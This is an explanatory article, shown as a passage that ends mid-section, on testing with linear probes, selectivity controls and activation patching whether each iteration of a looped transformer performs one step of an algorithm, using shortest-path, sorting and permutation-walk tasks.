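# Testing whether a recurrent iteration implements an algorithm step with probes and interventions

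## What would it mean for one iteration to perform one step of an algorithm?

Most of today's language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer turns each token of its input (a word, digit or symbol) into a vector of numbers, and a series of layers then updates those vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. The vectors that one layer passes to the next are the hidden state, with one vector per input position. After the last layer, an output layer converts a vector into a score for every possible next token, and the top-scoring token is the network's answer.

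In an ordinary, or untied, transformer every layer has its own weights and runs once. A looped transformer has a short block of layers and runs the whole block several times, feeding its output back in as input. Each pass through the block is an iteration. Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Transformers*, proposed the design because a fixed stack of distinct layers gives up something that older recurrent networks had, a bias toward learning iterative procedures. Write $h^{(t)}$ for the hidden state after iteration $t$, $h^{(0)}$ for the embedded input and $F$ for the shared block. The basic update is then

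$$h^{(t)} = F(h^{(t-1)}), \qquad t = 1, \dots, T.$$

An untied transformer instead computes $h^{(\ell)} = g_\ell(h^{(\ell-1)})$, with a different function $g_\ell$ at every layer. A block of $L$ layers that runs $T$ times performs $LT$ layer evaluations, so its natural comparison is an untied transformer with $LT$ layers. The two do about the same amount of computation, but the untied transformer has many more parameters. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) runs a four-layer block with 3.22 million parameters for eight iterations, and its matching 32-layer untied network has 25.72 million.

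Many looped transformers add something to the plain update. One common addition is an iteration embedding, a vector $\tau_t$ that depends only on the iteration number, which gives $h^{(t)} = F(h^{(t-1)} + \tau_t)$. Sesodia and colleagues learn this vector in training, while Dehghani and colleagues used a fixed pattern of sines and cosines. Another is input injection, which feeds the original input back in at every iteration. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, use the simplest form, $h^{(t)} = F(h^{(t-1)} + h^{(0)})$. Under the plain update, only the hidden state differs from one iteration to the next, so any change in the block's behaviour has to come through it. An iteration embedding also marks which iteration it is, so the block can learn to do one thing at iteration 2 and another at iteration 5. With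 input injection, the hidden state need not carry the problem along with the partial result.

An algorithm keeps some variables and changes them by a fixed rule. One application of the rule is a step, and the trace is the list of values the variables take on a given input. In a shortest-path algorithm, the variable might be a table of the best distance found so far to every node, and a step might be one round of updates to that table. Much of the work on looped transformers uses a simpler task, the permutation walk. The input lists the arrows of a cycle in shuffled order, and the network must follow them for a given number of hops from a start node. The variable is the current node and a step follows one arrow, so a four-hop walk from node 3 might have the trace 3, 11, 6, 2, 9. If one iteration performs one step, the third iteration should turn a hidden state that represents node 6 into one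 that represents node 2.

### Why the architecture does not settle the matter

When a language model reasons by chain of thought, it writes its intermediate results as text that a reader can check, though the text may not be a faithful record. A looped transformer keeps its intermediate results in the hidden state, so there is no text to check. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for intermediate results in Huginn-3.5B, a looped language model. They gave it small sums like 2 × 3 + 1 and decoded the hidden state as it changed, expecting the 6 to appear before the 7. Both numbers rose in the ranking of likely tokens during the early iterations, and the final result ranked above the intermediate one for most of that rise. The researchers concluded that there was little evidence of a readable chain of thought, but they did not rule out one that their tools had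 missed.

A loop that reuses one set of weights need not repeat one operation, because $F$ can contain branches and the hidden state that enters it is different every time. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any transformer with $L$ layers, of which at most $R$ are distinct, there is a looped transformer with a one-layer block that computes the same outputs in $L$ iterations. The block is wider and has, among other things, $R$ times as many attention heads. So a loop can imitate a stack of entirely different layers, one per iteration. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes two readings of weight sharing. In the first, looping is only a way to build a deep stack with fewer parameters, and the repeated weights have no other significance. In the second, the network is "one programme run repeatedly". The paper's measurements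 support both, depending on whether one compares iterations by their effect on the final output or within each iteration's own frame.

Training usually leaves the choice open as well. A loss computed only on the final answer does not directly constrain the steps leading to it. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, trained a two-layer block for eight iterations on eight-hop permutation walks and then applied the output layer after every iteration. In the same trained network, the decoded node moved mainly one hop per iteration on some walks and mainly two on others.

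In larger models, an iteration may not correspond to a step of any algorithm. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, studied four looped language models and found that each iteration tends to repeat the stages an ordinary model goes through once over its whole depth, from mixing information across tokens to refining the prediction of the next one. In three of the four, the hidden state also settled quickly into a cycle that further iterations barely changed. This looks more like repeatedly refining a whole answer than executing a list of instructions in order, although such coarse measures could miss an underlying algorithm.

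### What proofs by construction show

A loop can run an algorithm, and several groups have written down weights that do it. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) divided the input sequence into instructions, memory and a scratchpad, and set the weights of a looped transformer by hand so that each cycle executes one instruction. One iteration therefore performs one step by design. With nine layers, the network runs SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is zero or less, which is enough for universal computation. The number of layers depends on what one instruction needs, not on the length of the program. Giannou and colleagues caution that their construction has nothing in common with how people train real language models.

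Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2024), in *Simulation of Graph Algorithms with Looped Transformers*, did the same for algorithms on graphs, and they give a definition of what it is to simulate a step. Let $h_F$ be the step, $h_T$ the network, $g_e$ an encoder that writes the algorithm's variables into the network's format, and $g_d$ a decoder that reads them back. The network simulates the step if, for every input $x$,

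$$h_F(x) = g_d(h_T(g_e(x))).$$

For one iteration to simulate a step of an algorithm, encoding the variables, running the network once and decoding must give the same result as performing the step directly. A transformer simulates an algorithm if it simulates every step.

Their main example is Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths by repeatedly visiting the nearest unvisited node and checking whether a route through it improves the distances to its neighbours. The hidden state is a table. Its top row holds global variables, such as the current node, and each further row holds one graph node's variables, such as its best distance so far. An extra kind of attention head multiplies by the graph's adjacency matrix to fetch the edge weights. To compare an old distance $d$ with a new candidate $c$, the feed-forward part computes

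$$\varepsilon^{-1}\phi(d - c) - \varepsilon^{-1}\phi(d - c - \varepsilon),$$

where $\phi$ replaces negative numbers by zero and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. The expression is 0 when $c$ is no better than $d$, 1 when $c$ is smaller by at least $\varepsilon$, and a ramp in between. Because every node has its own row, a single pass makes this comparison for all nodes at once. Seventeen layers and three attention heads suffice for Dijkstra's algorithm, and the width of the network does not grow with the graph, though finite numerical precision limits how large a graph it can handle. Similar constructions cover breadth-first search (17 layers), depth-first search (15) and a method for finding strongly connected components (22).

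In the Dijkstra construction, finding the nearest unvisited node takes a number of operations that grows with the graph, so the block spreads the search over many iterations, and binary flags freeze the other variables until the search finishes. Even though people built this network by hand to run Dijkstra's algorithm, each iteration performs one step of a rewritten version in which the nested loops have become a single loop. Whether one iteration performs one step of the algorithm therefore depends on whether we mean this version or the textbook one.

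These proofs establish that suitable weights exist, but they provide little information about which weights training finds. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis explain why training might not find the suitable ones. The comparison above has to approximate a sudden jump, so the good weights lie in a narrow, steep region of the loss, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ makes that region harder to reach.

Existence proofs also tend to support incompatible algorithms. Saunshi and colleagues constructed a one-layer block that combines $n$ elements of any finite group (for instance, permutations applied one after another) in parallel, taking about $\log_2 n$ iterations. They also proved that a looped transformer can work serially, reproducing $m$ steps of another transformer's chain of thought in $m$ iterations. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers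 to output all the running products of a sequence of group elements. The networks that learned the task used a serial method, in which the correct answers spread along the sequence by a constant number of positions per iteration. Ordinary transformers of standard depth learned the parallel method on the same family of tasks.

Training runs of the same design sometimes have different outcomes. Kuo and colleagues trained looped transformers on binary addition with fewer than 20 digits and tested them on up to 60. Among runs that did about equally well on short sums, some stayed accurate far beyond the training lengths and others lost accuracy sharply just past them. When the number of iterations matched the number of digits, the standard deviation of accuracy on long sums was 0.122 across runs. For untied transformers it was below 0.01, because every run failed on long sums.

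Theory can sometimes establish what a trained network computes. *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (2026) concerns one of the simplest iterative algorithms, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix and rescales it until it lines up with the matrix's dominant direction. For the tasks that interest people most, though, there is no such proof, so researchers have to examine the trained network itself.

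### Four claims inside one sentence

The statement "each iteration performs a step of the algorithm" combines several claims that can be true or false separately. Let $v_k$ be the algorithm's variable after $k$ steps and $S$ the step, so that $v_{k+1} = S(v_k)$. Let $D$ be a method for reading the variable from the hidden state.

- The variable is *encoded*. After iteration $t$, $D(h^{(t)})$ equals $v_k$ for some $k$, including on inputs that played no part in choosing $D$.
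- The variable is *used*. Later iterations and the final answer depend on the part of the hidden state that $D$ reads.
- The variable is *updated* as the algorithm would update it. If the hidden state stands for a value $v$, one more iteration makes it stand for $S(v)$, or for $S$ applied $p$ times if the network takes $p$ steps per iteration. This should hold for any value that $v$ can take, including one that an experimenter has put there.
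- The iterations keep a definite *pace*. There is a rule, such as $k = pt$, that tells which step the network has reached after each iteration.

Showing that a hidden state encodes a variable takes different evidence from showing that the network uses it. The usual test for encoding is a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a chosen variable from a frozen network's hidden state. A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the variable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a hidden state can contain leftover information that no later computation uses. Testing use requires intervening on the hidden state, and activation patching does this by replacing part of the state in one run with the corresponding part from another run and letting the computation finish.

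Evidence about updating is harder to get, because the experimenter must change the network, make the matching change in the algorithm, and check that the two still agree. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) define this kind of agreement precisely. Agreement is often partial. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar and Magliacane (2025) describe this as a typical problem, with the proposed algorithm capturing only some of what the network does. Finally, testing pace requires readings after every iteration, on inputs that need different numbers of steps.

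Networks satisfy some of these claims and fail others. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on questions that chain two facts, such as "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*", where the network must first find John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. Their artificial facts covered 2,000 entities, and 5 percent of the facts never appeared in any two-fact training question. On questions made from those facts, an untied eight-layer transformer still encoded the intermediate entity in readable form but never completed the second lookup. Kohli and colleagues' explanation is that training did not push the deeper layers to store those facts. A looped transformer of the same total depth, which can look up the same facts on its second iteration, eventually learned to answer these questions.

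A network can go through an algorithm's steps in the right order without performing one step per iteration. On eight-hop walks, the eight-iteration network of Sesodia and colleagues moved through the nodes in order, but it needed about two iterations for the first hop and later made two hops in one iteration. If it had made two hops in every iteration, each iteration would still perform one step of a slightly different algorithm, in which a step follows two arrows. No fixed definition of a step fits an uneven pace.

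A network could also produce the right trace without updating anything. If the block receives the input at every iteration, it could in principle compute the third node from scratch at iteration 3, ignoring the second node it computed at iteration 2. A probe would find the right node at each iteration, but the claim that each iteration updates the previous result would be false.

The update also has to be specified carefully. The networks of Wu and colleagues reached the target node and stayed there, even when the loop ran for up to 16 iterations. A rule that always follows the next arrow would have moved past it. The step must instead be something like "follow the arrow if any hops remain". The trace therefore has a second variable, the number of hops left, and each of the four claims applies to that variable too.

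## How is a task chosen so that every step can be checked?

To test any of the four claims, an experimenter needs to know the algorithm's trace on every input. Nobody can write down the correct intermediate states for continuing ordinary text, such as a newspaper article. Sesodia and colleagues give this as part of the reason why studies of large looped language models haven't settled what an iteration does. Most researchers therefore use small artificial tasks, for which a few lines of ordinary code produce the trace.

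Most tasks can be solved by several algorithms, so the task needs more than a known trace. The task and its inputs must be chosen so that the plausible algorithms differ in at least one intermediate value. Otherwise, finding the intermediate values in the hidden state doesn't show which algorithm the network runs. It must also be impossible to reach the answer without those values, which is harder to ensure.

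### Three algorithms on one graph

An example task is to find the shortest distance from S to each of the other nodes in a graph with five one-way edges: S→A of length 4, S→B of length 1, B→A of length 2, A→C of length 1 and C→D of length 3. The shortest distances are 3 for A, 1 for B, 4 for C and 7 for D.

The Bellman–Ford algorithm keeps a table of the best distance found so far to each node, with ∞ for nodes it has not reached. In each round it goes through every edge and checks, using the previous round's table, whether that edge gives a shorter route to the node at its end. *A Faster Undirected Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm* (2026) recalls the proof of what a round achieves: after round $i$, the table holds the length of the shortest path with at most $i$ edges. The last edge of such a path leaves some node $x$, and the previous table already holds the best way to reach $x$ with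 one edge fewer. (The proof is for undirected graphs, but the argument works for one-way edges too.)

Dijkstra's algorithm, which Back de Luca and Fountoulakis built into a transformer by hand, solves the same equations,

$$d(S,t) = \min_{(v,t)} \big[ d(S,v) + \ell(v,t) \big],$$

where $\ell(v,t)$ is the length of the edge from $v$ to $t$. *From Dynamic Programs to Greedy Algorithms* (2025) derives it from them by choosing the order in which to compute the distances, which works as long as no edge has negative length. Each visit, nearest node first, settles a node: the algorithm treats its distance as final and updates only the nodes its edges lead to. *A Coalgebraic Dijkstra Algorithm* (2026) describes this as Bellman–Ford with some states frozen and the updates applied selectively.

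Path doubling is a third option. It keeps a matrix $M$ of distances between all pairs of nodes, starting from the single edges, and repeatedly "squares" it by trying every possible midpoint:

$$M'_{ij} = \min_k \,(M_{ik} + M_{kj}).$$

Each squaring doubles the maximum number of edges in a path. The table below gives the distances to A, B, C and D, in that order, after each step of the three algorithms. For path doubling, it gives only the matrix row for S.

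| After step | Bellman–Ford | Dijkstra | Path doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞, ∞, ∞, ∞ | ∞, ∞, ∞, ∞ | 4, 1, ∞, ∞ |
| 1 | 4, 1, ∞, ∞ | 4, 1, ∞, ∞ (settles S) | 3, 1, 5, ∞ |
| 2 | 3, 1, 5, ∞ | 3, 1, ∞, ∞ (settles B) | 3, 1, 4, 7 |
| 3 | 3, 1, 4, 8 | 3, 1, 4, ∞ (settles A) | finished |
| 4 | 3, 1, 4, 7 | 3, 1, 4, 7 (settles C) | |

Bellman–Ford and Dijkstra give the same distances after one step but differ after two. At that point Bellman–Ford has 5 for C, because it has followed the slow direct edge to A and then the edge to C, whereas Dijkstra has not yet used any edge out of A. After three steps they also differ on D, where Bellman–Ford has 8 and Dijkstra has ∞.

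These temporary wrong values are the most useful entries in the table. A network might represent D's final value of 7 for many reasons, since it is the answer to the task. It would have little reason to represent the 8, the length of the route S–A–C–D, unless it were working through the rounds.

Without the edge from S to A, the graph is a simple chain, and the Bellman–Ford and Dijkstra tables are identical after every step. A network tested only on chains could therefore match both algorithms perfectly.

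Two algorithms can also produce the same values if the model runs several steps of one of them per iteration. On this graph, a looped transformer that ran two Bellman–Ford rounds per iteration would produce the same row for S as one that squared the matrix once per iteration: 3, 1, 5, ∞ and then 3, 1, 4, 7. The two can differ only from the third iteration, when the first covers paths of up to six edges and the second covers up to eight, so telling them apart this way requires a graph in which some shortest path has at least seven edges. The alternative is to look for a number that only path doubling computes, such as the distance of 4 from A to D. That distance is in the matrix after one squaring, but Bellman–Ford from S never needs it.

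The name "Bellman–Ford" covers more than one sequence of steps. Many implementations overwrite the table as they go instead of reading from the previous round's copy. If such a version processes the five edges in the order listed above, it sets A to 4, B to 1, A to 3, C to 4 and D to 7, and finishes in one round. A researcher who finds no match with the four-row trace has therefore ruled out only the version that produced that trace.

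### Two ways to sort five numbers

Sorting also shows how much evidence a single matching state provides. Insertion sort takes the next number in the list and moves it left to its place among the numbers before it. Selection sort finds the smallest number not yet placed and swaps it into the next position from the left. The two algorithms sort the list 5, 2, 4, 1, 3 as follows:

| After step | Insertion sort | Selection sort |
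|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 2, 4, 1, 3 | 5, 2, 4, 1, 3 |
| 1 | 2, 5, 4, 1, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 3 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 5, 1, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

Insertion sort and selection sort both take four steps, and both pass through 1, 2, 4, 5, 3. If a probe finds that list in the hidden state after some iteration, either algorithm could have produced it. The order of the states distinguishes them, because insertion sort passes through 2, 4, 5, 1, 3 before that list and finishes in the next step, whereas selection sort still has to pass through 1, 2, 3, 5, 4. The iteration number isn't enough, since a network might do three insertions in its first iteration and reach the list that selection sort reaches after one step.

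Selection sort also has the same list after steps 1 and 2, because the 2 is already in place, but its third step differs from its second. The algorithm's state must therefore include a count of finished positions as well as the list, just as the permutation walk needs a count of the hops left. A researcher who decodes only the list hasn't checked the count.

### Writing the predictions down first

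Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, worked this way on ordinary untied language models. The network is given a few objects in a row and a sequence of rearrangements, and must output the arrangement after each one. Before examining the trained networks, they set out four algorithms that could solve the task and, for each one, derived what a probe should find at each layer if the network ran it.

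- A step-by-step algorithm composes one rearrangement per layer. On sequences of length $T$, a probe at layer $l$ should then read the correct arrangement at a fraction $l/T$ of the positions.
- A doubling algorithm combines neighbouring groups of rearrangements, as in path doubling, so the fraction should grow as $2^l/T$.
- A fully parallel algorithm gets every position right after some fixed number of layers, however long the sequence.
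- A mixed algorithm first works out the parity of each arrangement (whether it takes an even or an odd number of swaps to produce), which needs only a few layers, and gets the rest by doubling. A probe for parity should succeed early and a probe for the full arrangement later.

A second set of predictions concerns activation patching. Suppose we change the first rearrangement in the sequence and then restore the original hidden states, at some layer, for the first $t$ positions only. If the algorithm goes step by step, the influence of the first rearrangement has moved $l$ positions along by layer $l$, so restoring fewer than $l$ positions should have no effect. If the distance it moves doubles with each layer instead, the number of positions we can restore without effect should also double.

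Li and colleagues trained their networks on sequences of 100 rearrangements. Some networks matched the doubling algorithm and others the mixed one, and sometimes two training runs that differed only in the order of the examples led to different algorithms. Probing and patching always identified the same algorithm for a given network. No network matched the step-by-step or the fully parallel algorithm. Li and colleagues call a matching pattern a necessary but not sufficient condition for a network to be using an algorithm, because an unlisted algorithm may leave the same pattern.

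The choice of task also limits which algorithms a model can use. With three objects, a fully parallel algorithm can use the same number of layers at any sequence length, but with five, as far as anyone knows, the number of layers has to grow with the logarithm of the length. An experimenter can therefore exclude the fully parallel algorithm by using five objects instead of three.

### Tasks that let a network skip steps

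Kohli and colleagues found a case where the other condition failed. Besides the two-fact questions, they trained looped transformers on much longer chains. Each question names a start entity and lists the relations to follow, and the network must give the entity at the end. On their first dataset, networks trained on chains of up to 40 hops still did well at 80. This seemed to mean that the networks could resolve several hops in a single layer, so the researchers investigated.

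One study ran a network on a 60-hop question and then on another, random 60-hop question. For every input position and every layer of every iteration, it replaced that one hidden state in the first run with its counterpart from the second and measured how much the score of the correct answer changed. Almost all of the large changes were at the last few relations in the list. The networks were mostly mapping a short ending of the question straight to an answer, without following the chain.

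This is because the relations sent different entities to the same one. Suppose each relation maps each of 200 entities to one of the 200 picked at random. Only about 126 different entities remain possible after one hop, about 94 after two and a handful after 60. The relations near the end of the chain therefore largely determine where it finishes, wherever it began.

Kohli and colleagues rebuilt the dataset so that each of its ten relations is a permutation of the 200 entities, so no two entities share a destination under the same relation. The answer then can't be predicted from the end of the list alone, because each of the 200 possible entities before that ending leads to a different one after it. On the new data, a network trained with eight iterations learned chains of up to 16 hops and extrapolated to 24 when run for more iterations, still far short of 80.

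Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, state the general condition. Let $G_t$ be the combined effect of all the steps that remain after step $t$. If $G_t(u) = G_t(v)$ for two different values $u$ and $v$, then a network can give the right answer without ever telling $u$ from $v$. One of their tasks makes this easy to see. It keeps a running number $s$ and updates it with each input $x$ by

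$$s_k = (s_{k-1}\, x_k + 1) \bmod M.$$

Suppose each step replaces $s$ with $xs + 1 \bmod M$, where $x$ is the input. With $M = 50$ and $x = 10$, the values 3 and 8 both become 31. If the next input is 5, the result is 6 whatever $s$ was before, so it depends only on those two inputs. With a prime modulus such as 11, multiplying by any nonzero $x$ keeps different values of $s$ different (with $x = 10$, 3 and 8 become 9 and 4), so the result still depends on the earlier value of $s$.

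Liang and colleagues trained two looped transformer designs on final answers only and tested them on sequences longer than those in training. The design with input injection succeeded for all five composite moduli they tried, including 50, but for only one of the three primes. At modulus 50, the researchers could not recover a full trace of the steps behind its correct answers. When they applied the output layer to the hidden state during the computation, they recovered the earlier values only weakly, and the expected sequence became clear mainly near the last few updates. The trace was much more complete at modulus 11 and nearly perfect on chains of permutation relations.

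On tasks that merge values, a missing trace is hard to interpret. The network may have skipped the steps, or it may have carried out all of them on a coarser variable. At modulus 50 with $x = 10$ coming next, for example, only the remainder of $s$ after division by 5 matters. A probe for the exact value could fail on a network that tracked this remainder correctly, so a researcher who uses such a task should probe for the coarser variable as well. Steps that never merge values are a cleaner option, but they appear to be harder for networks to learn. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the network having to preserve more information.

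Permutations don't force a network to go hop by hop, either. It could compute where every node leads after two hops, then four, then eight, and answer an eight-hop question after three doublings without visiting most of the nodes in between. Ruling this out requires looking for the intermediate nodes inside the network, because the task design alone can't do it.

#### Walking the other way round

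The permutation walk has a loophole when the permutation is a single cycle. On a cycle of $N$ nodes, $H$ hops forward end at the same node as $N - H$ hops backward. Sesodia and colleagues used 16 nodes and up to 15 hops, so a network that can go in either direction never needs more than eight hops, and it can answer a 15-hop question with one hop backward. Wu and colleagues used ten-node cycles so that they could read progress from the node's index, and on these cycles the target eight hops ahead is two hops behind.

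Sesodia and colleagues tested which direction the network walked by probing for the nodes along each route. They used 12-hop questions that could also be answered in four backward hops, and trained a probe for each node on either route. They measured selectivity, the probe's accuracy minus that of the same probe trained on shuffled labels. In a looped transformer with a two-layer block and 16 iterations, all twelve forward nodes reached a selectivity between 0.92 and 0.96, and from the second node on, later nodes peaked at later iterations. The three nodes found only on the backward route peaked at 0.29. The pattern was the same for 10-hop questions. This is fairly strong evidence that the network walked forward even when the backward route was shorter, though it comes from a single training run.

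They also repeated the training on cycles of 32 nodes, where the forward route is always the shorter one for up to 15 hops, and performance dropped sharply. The looped transformer with a four-layer block and eight iterations solved the first six hop lengths in one of three runs and at most one length in each of the other two, while the untied 32-layer transformer never got past a single hop. Success at "15 hops" on 16 nodes is therefore evidence for about eight sequential steps. The drop doesn't show that the networks on the smaller cycles were walking backward, because a longer list of edges also makes each hop harder.

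#### Copying an earlier answer

The layout of the prompt can also reveal answers. To save computation, Sesodia and colleagues put five questions about the same cycle in each prompt, all with the same number of hops. Start nodes can repeat, and if the last question repeats an earlier start node, its answer is already in the prompt. A network that only copies earlier answers scores about 0.36 on the digits of the last answer, which could easily be mistaken for partial mastery of the walk. The researchers therefore counted a run as successful only above 0.8. When analyzing trained networks, they instead scored the first question, which has no earlier answers to copy, and required every digit to be right. Under that scoring, a network that always writes the same node scores only 1 in 16.

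The two measures can differ. One looped transformer passed the 0.8 threshold on the last question at every hop length, but answered only 65% of first questions correctly on four-hop walks. Copying may explain part of this gap, and the stricter scoring probably explains some too.

### Path-finding by unexpected algorithms

Even after the shortcuts are closed, the network may use an algorithm that nobody has thought of. Two studies of untied transformers, in which layers take the place of iterations, found networks that solved path tasks by methods most people would not have proposed first.

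In the earlier work, *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer network on binary trees of 16 nodes. The input lists the edges in shuffled order, then a goal node and the root, and the network must write the path from the root to the goal. It wrote the correct path for 99.7% of unseen trees.

The network writes the path from the top down but mostly searches for it from the bottom up. The first layer attaches to each node the name of its parent, and copies the goal to the position where the network will write its next node. Each later layer then moves up one level, from the node it has reached to that node's parent. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that this direction is easier because a parent can have several children, so the way down is ambiguous until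 one knows the way up.

To test the climbing account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the output of one layer's attention head with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the level the head should have reached. If the account is right, the swap should not reduce performance. The network kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five edges, the longest that five climbing layers can cover.

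For longer paths, the network also used two other mechanisms. It used some input positions that carry nothing useful, such as the commas between edges, as working memory, where it climbed the tree from other nodes in parallel and later joined the resulting path segments. When the researchers replaced the contents of these positions after the fourth layer, answers did not change on paths of up to four edges, changed slightly on five-edge paths, and changed a lot on longer ones. The last two layers also applied a rule of thumb, raising the scores of the current node's children that are not dead ends. A test that compared each layer with the next node down from the root would have used the wrong sequence, and a test for climbing alone would have passed only on short paths.

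Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, gave a six-layer transformer a graph without cycles, a start node and a goal, and asked for the next node on a path between them. They designed the training graphs carefully because, in graphs with randomly placed edges, the goal is usually only one or two steps away. A network trained on such graphs did poorly even on five-step searches, although its training data included some.

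The generator therefore fixes how far ahead the network has to search and spreads that distance evenly over the examples. It starts with a chain from the start to the goal and adds other chains of about the same length, so that the right direction doesn't stand out. This still leaves clues, because the start has no incoming edge and every other node has exactly one. So the generator adds a chain that leads into the start and extra nodes with edges in both directions, then shuffles the node names. A network trained on these graphs was almost perfect on all three kinds of graph tested.

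Saparov and colleagues expected this network to store, for every node, the set of nodes reachable from it (or the set that can reach it), and each layer to merge sets, so that they could double in size. This is path doubling without the distances. They changed attention weights one at a time to find those that mattered for the answer, then changed the input to find which nodes each of these weights depended on. They did this for 2,000 unseen graphs and counted a graph as explained if an unbroken series of merges connected every node on the path to the output. Almost all the graphs passed, and the same analysis of an untrained network found no such series. The analysis discarded any operation that did not fit the account, so, as they acknowledge, it doesn't rule out a heuristic that runs alongside the merging.

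Layers also often merged smaller sets than they could have, probably because the longest searches in training were 20 steps, which take only five doublings to cover, and the network had six layers. So the sets neither grew by one step per layer nor doubled. A test against the exact trace of either algorithm would have rejected this network, even though it builds its answer from intermediate results that can be named and checked.

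## What does a probe at each iteration measure?

Once a task supplies a trace, an experimenter can look for it in the hidden state. The usual method is to fit a small linear probe for each pairing of network depth and algorithm step, then arrange the probes' scores in a grid. If the network works through the steps in order, later steps should become readable at greater depths.

### Building the grid

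Sesodia and colleagues probed looped and untied transformers on the permutation walk in this way. The procedure below is for an eight-hop walk and a four-layer block that runs for eight iterations.

1. Run the trained network on fresh inputs. They generated 5,000 new prompts, each with a shuffled list of 16 arrows and five questions, which makes 25,000 questions.
2. Save the hidden state after every layer of every iteration, at one fixed input position. They chose the space just before the answer, where the network has to produce the answer's first digit. Counting the embedded input, this gives 33 saved states per question.
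3. Label each saved state with the algorithm's variable at every step. Here each state gets eight labels, the nodes the walk reaches after one hop, two hops and so on.
4. Fit a separate linear probe for each pair of depth and hop, 264 in all. A probe multiplies the 256 numbers in the state by a learned matrix to get a score for each of the 16 nodes, and its guess is the node with the highest score.
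5. Test the probes on inputs that played no part in the fitting. They fitted on 4,000 prompts and tested on the other 1,000. Splitting by prompt matters because the five questions in a prompt share a cycle.
6. Fit every probe again on shuffled labels and subtract its accuracy.

The result is the selectivity of the probe for hop $h$ at layer $\ell$:

$$S_{\ell,h} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{real}}(\ell,h) - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{shuffled}}(\ell,h).$$

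Selectivity is close to 1 when a linear probe can read the node almost perfectly and close to 0 when it can't. Random guessing is right one time in 16, and no probe fitted to shuffled labels scored above 0.19. Sesodia and colleagues count a node as decodable if its selectivity is at least 0.5, and they record the first layer at which this happens. The threshold is a convention, and a node with a selectivity of 0.45 counts as not decodable even though the probe finds it far more often than chance would.

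The same procedure, applied to an untrained looped transformer on four-hop walks, gave accuracy within 0.008 of chance for every layer and hop, so the signal in the trained networks comes from training.

### What the control subtracts

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced selectivity in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* because a probe's high accuracy may reflect what the probe learned and have little to do with what the network computed. If a hidden state preserves all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn to compute almost anything from it.

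They tested probes on ELMo, an earlier language model, using the task of labelling each word with one of 45 parts of speech. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can only succeed at this by recognising the word and memorising its label. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, and the difference of 26.0 points is its selectivity. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network's accuracy is much weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes because it memorises labels so well.

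Selectivity also changed which layer of ELMo looked better. The first layer gave slightly higher accuracy (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). This matters for a grid because its purpose is to compare depths.

The shuffled labels in the permutation walk are a weaker control than Hewitt and Liang's random labels, which are fixed for each word, so what a probe memorises still helps it on new sentences. With shuffled labels, nothing the probe memorises carries over to new prompts, and the control stays near chance however flexible the probe is. Subtracting the control's accuracy therefore does little more than remove the chance rate. The probe can't do the walk itself mainly because it is linear. Following an arrow means looking up an entry that depends on both the current node and the cycle, and a linear map of the two generally can't do that.

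The meaning of selectivity also depends on the control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict, from a hidden state in a written chain of thought, whether patching with that state will succeed. Patches from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only the state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and selectivity against it measures what the probe reads beyond position. A second control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, and selectivity against it measures whether the probe can separate successes from failures at the same position. All 50 main probes passed the second test, with average margins of 0.284 and 0.263 in two language models, on a scale where a perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

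### Probing without the steps in between

An early study that probed a looped transformer after each iteration shows what is lost when the experimenter has no full trace. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers Are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, gave a network 40 examples of a linear function and asked for its value at a new point. Each example pairs 20 numbers $x$ with the output $y = w^{\top}x$, and the weights $w$ change from prompt to prompt. With the examples' inputs stacked in a matrix $X$ and their outputs in a vector $y$, the best-fitting weights are

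$$w_{\text{ols}} = (X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}y.$$

The matrix inverse is hard for a transformer to learn. Gradient descent avoids computing the inverse by starting from a guess for $w$ and repeatedly subtracting a small multiple of $X^{\top}(Xw - y)$. Yang and colleagues hoped that a looped transformer, here a single layer with input injection, would learn such an iterative method.

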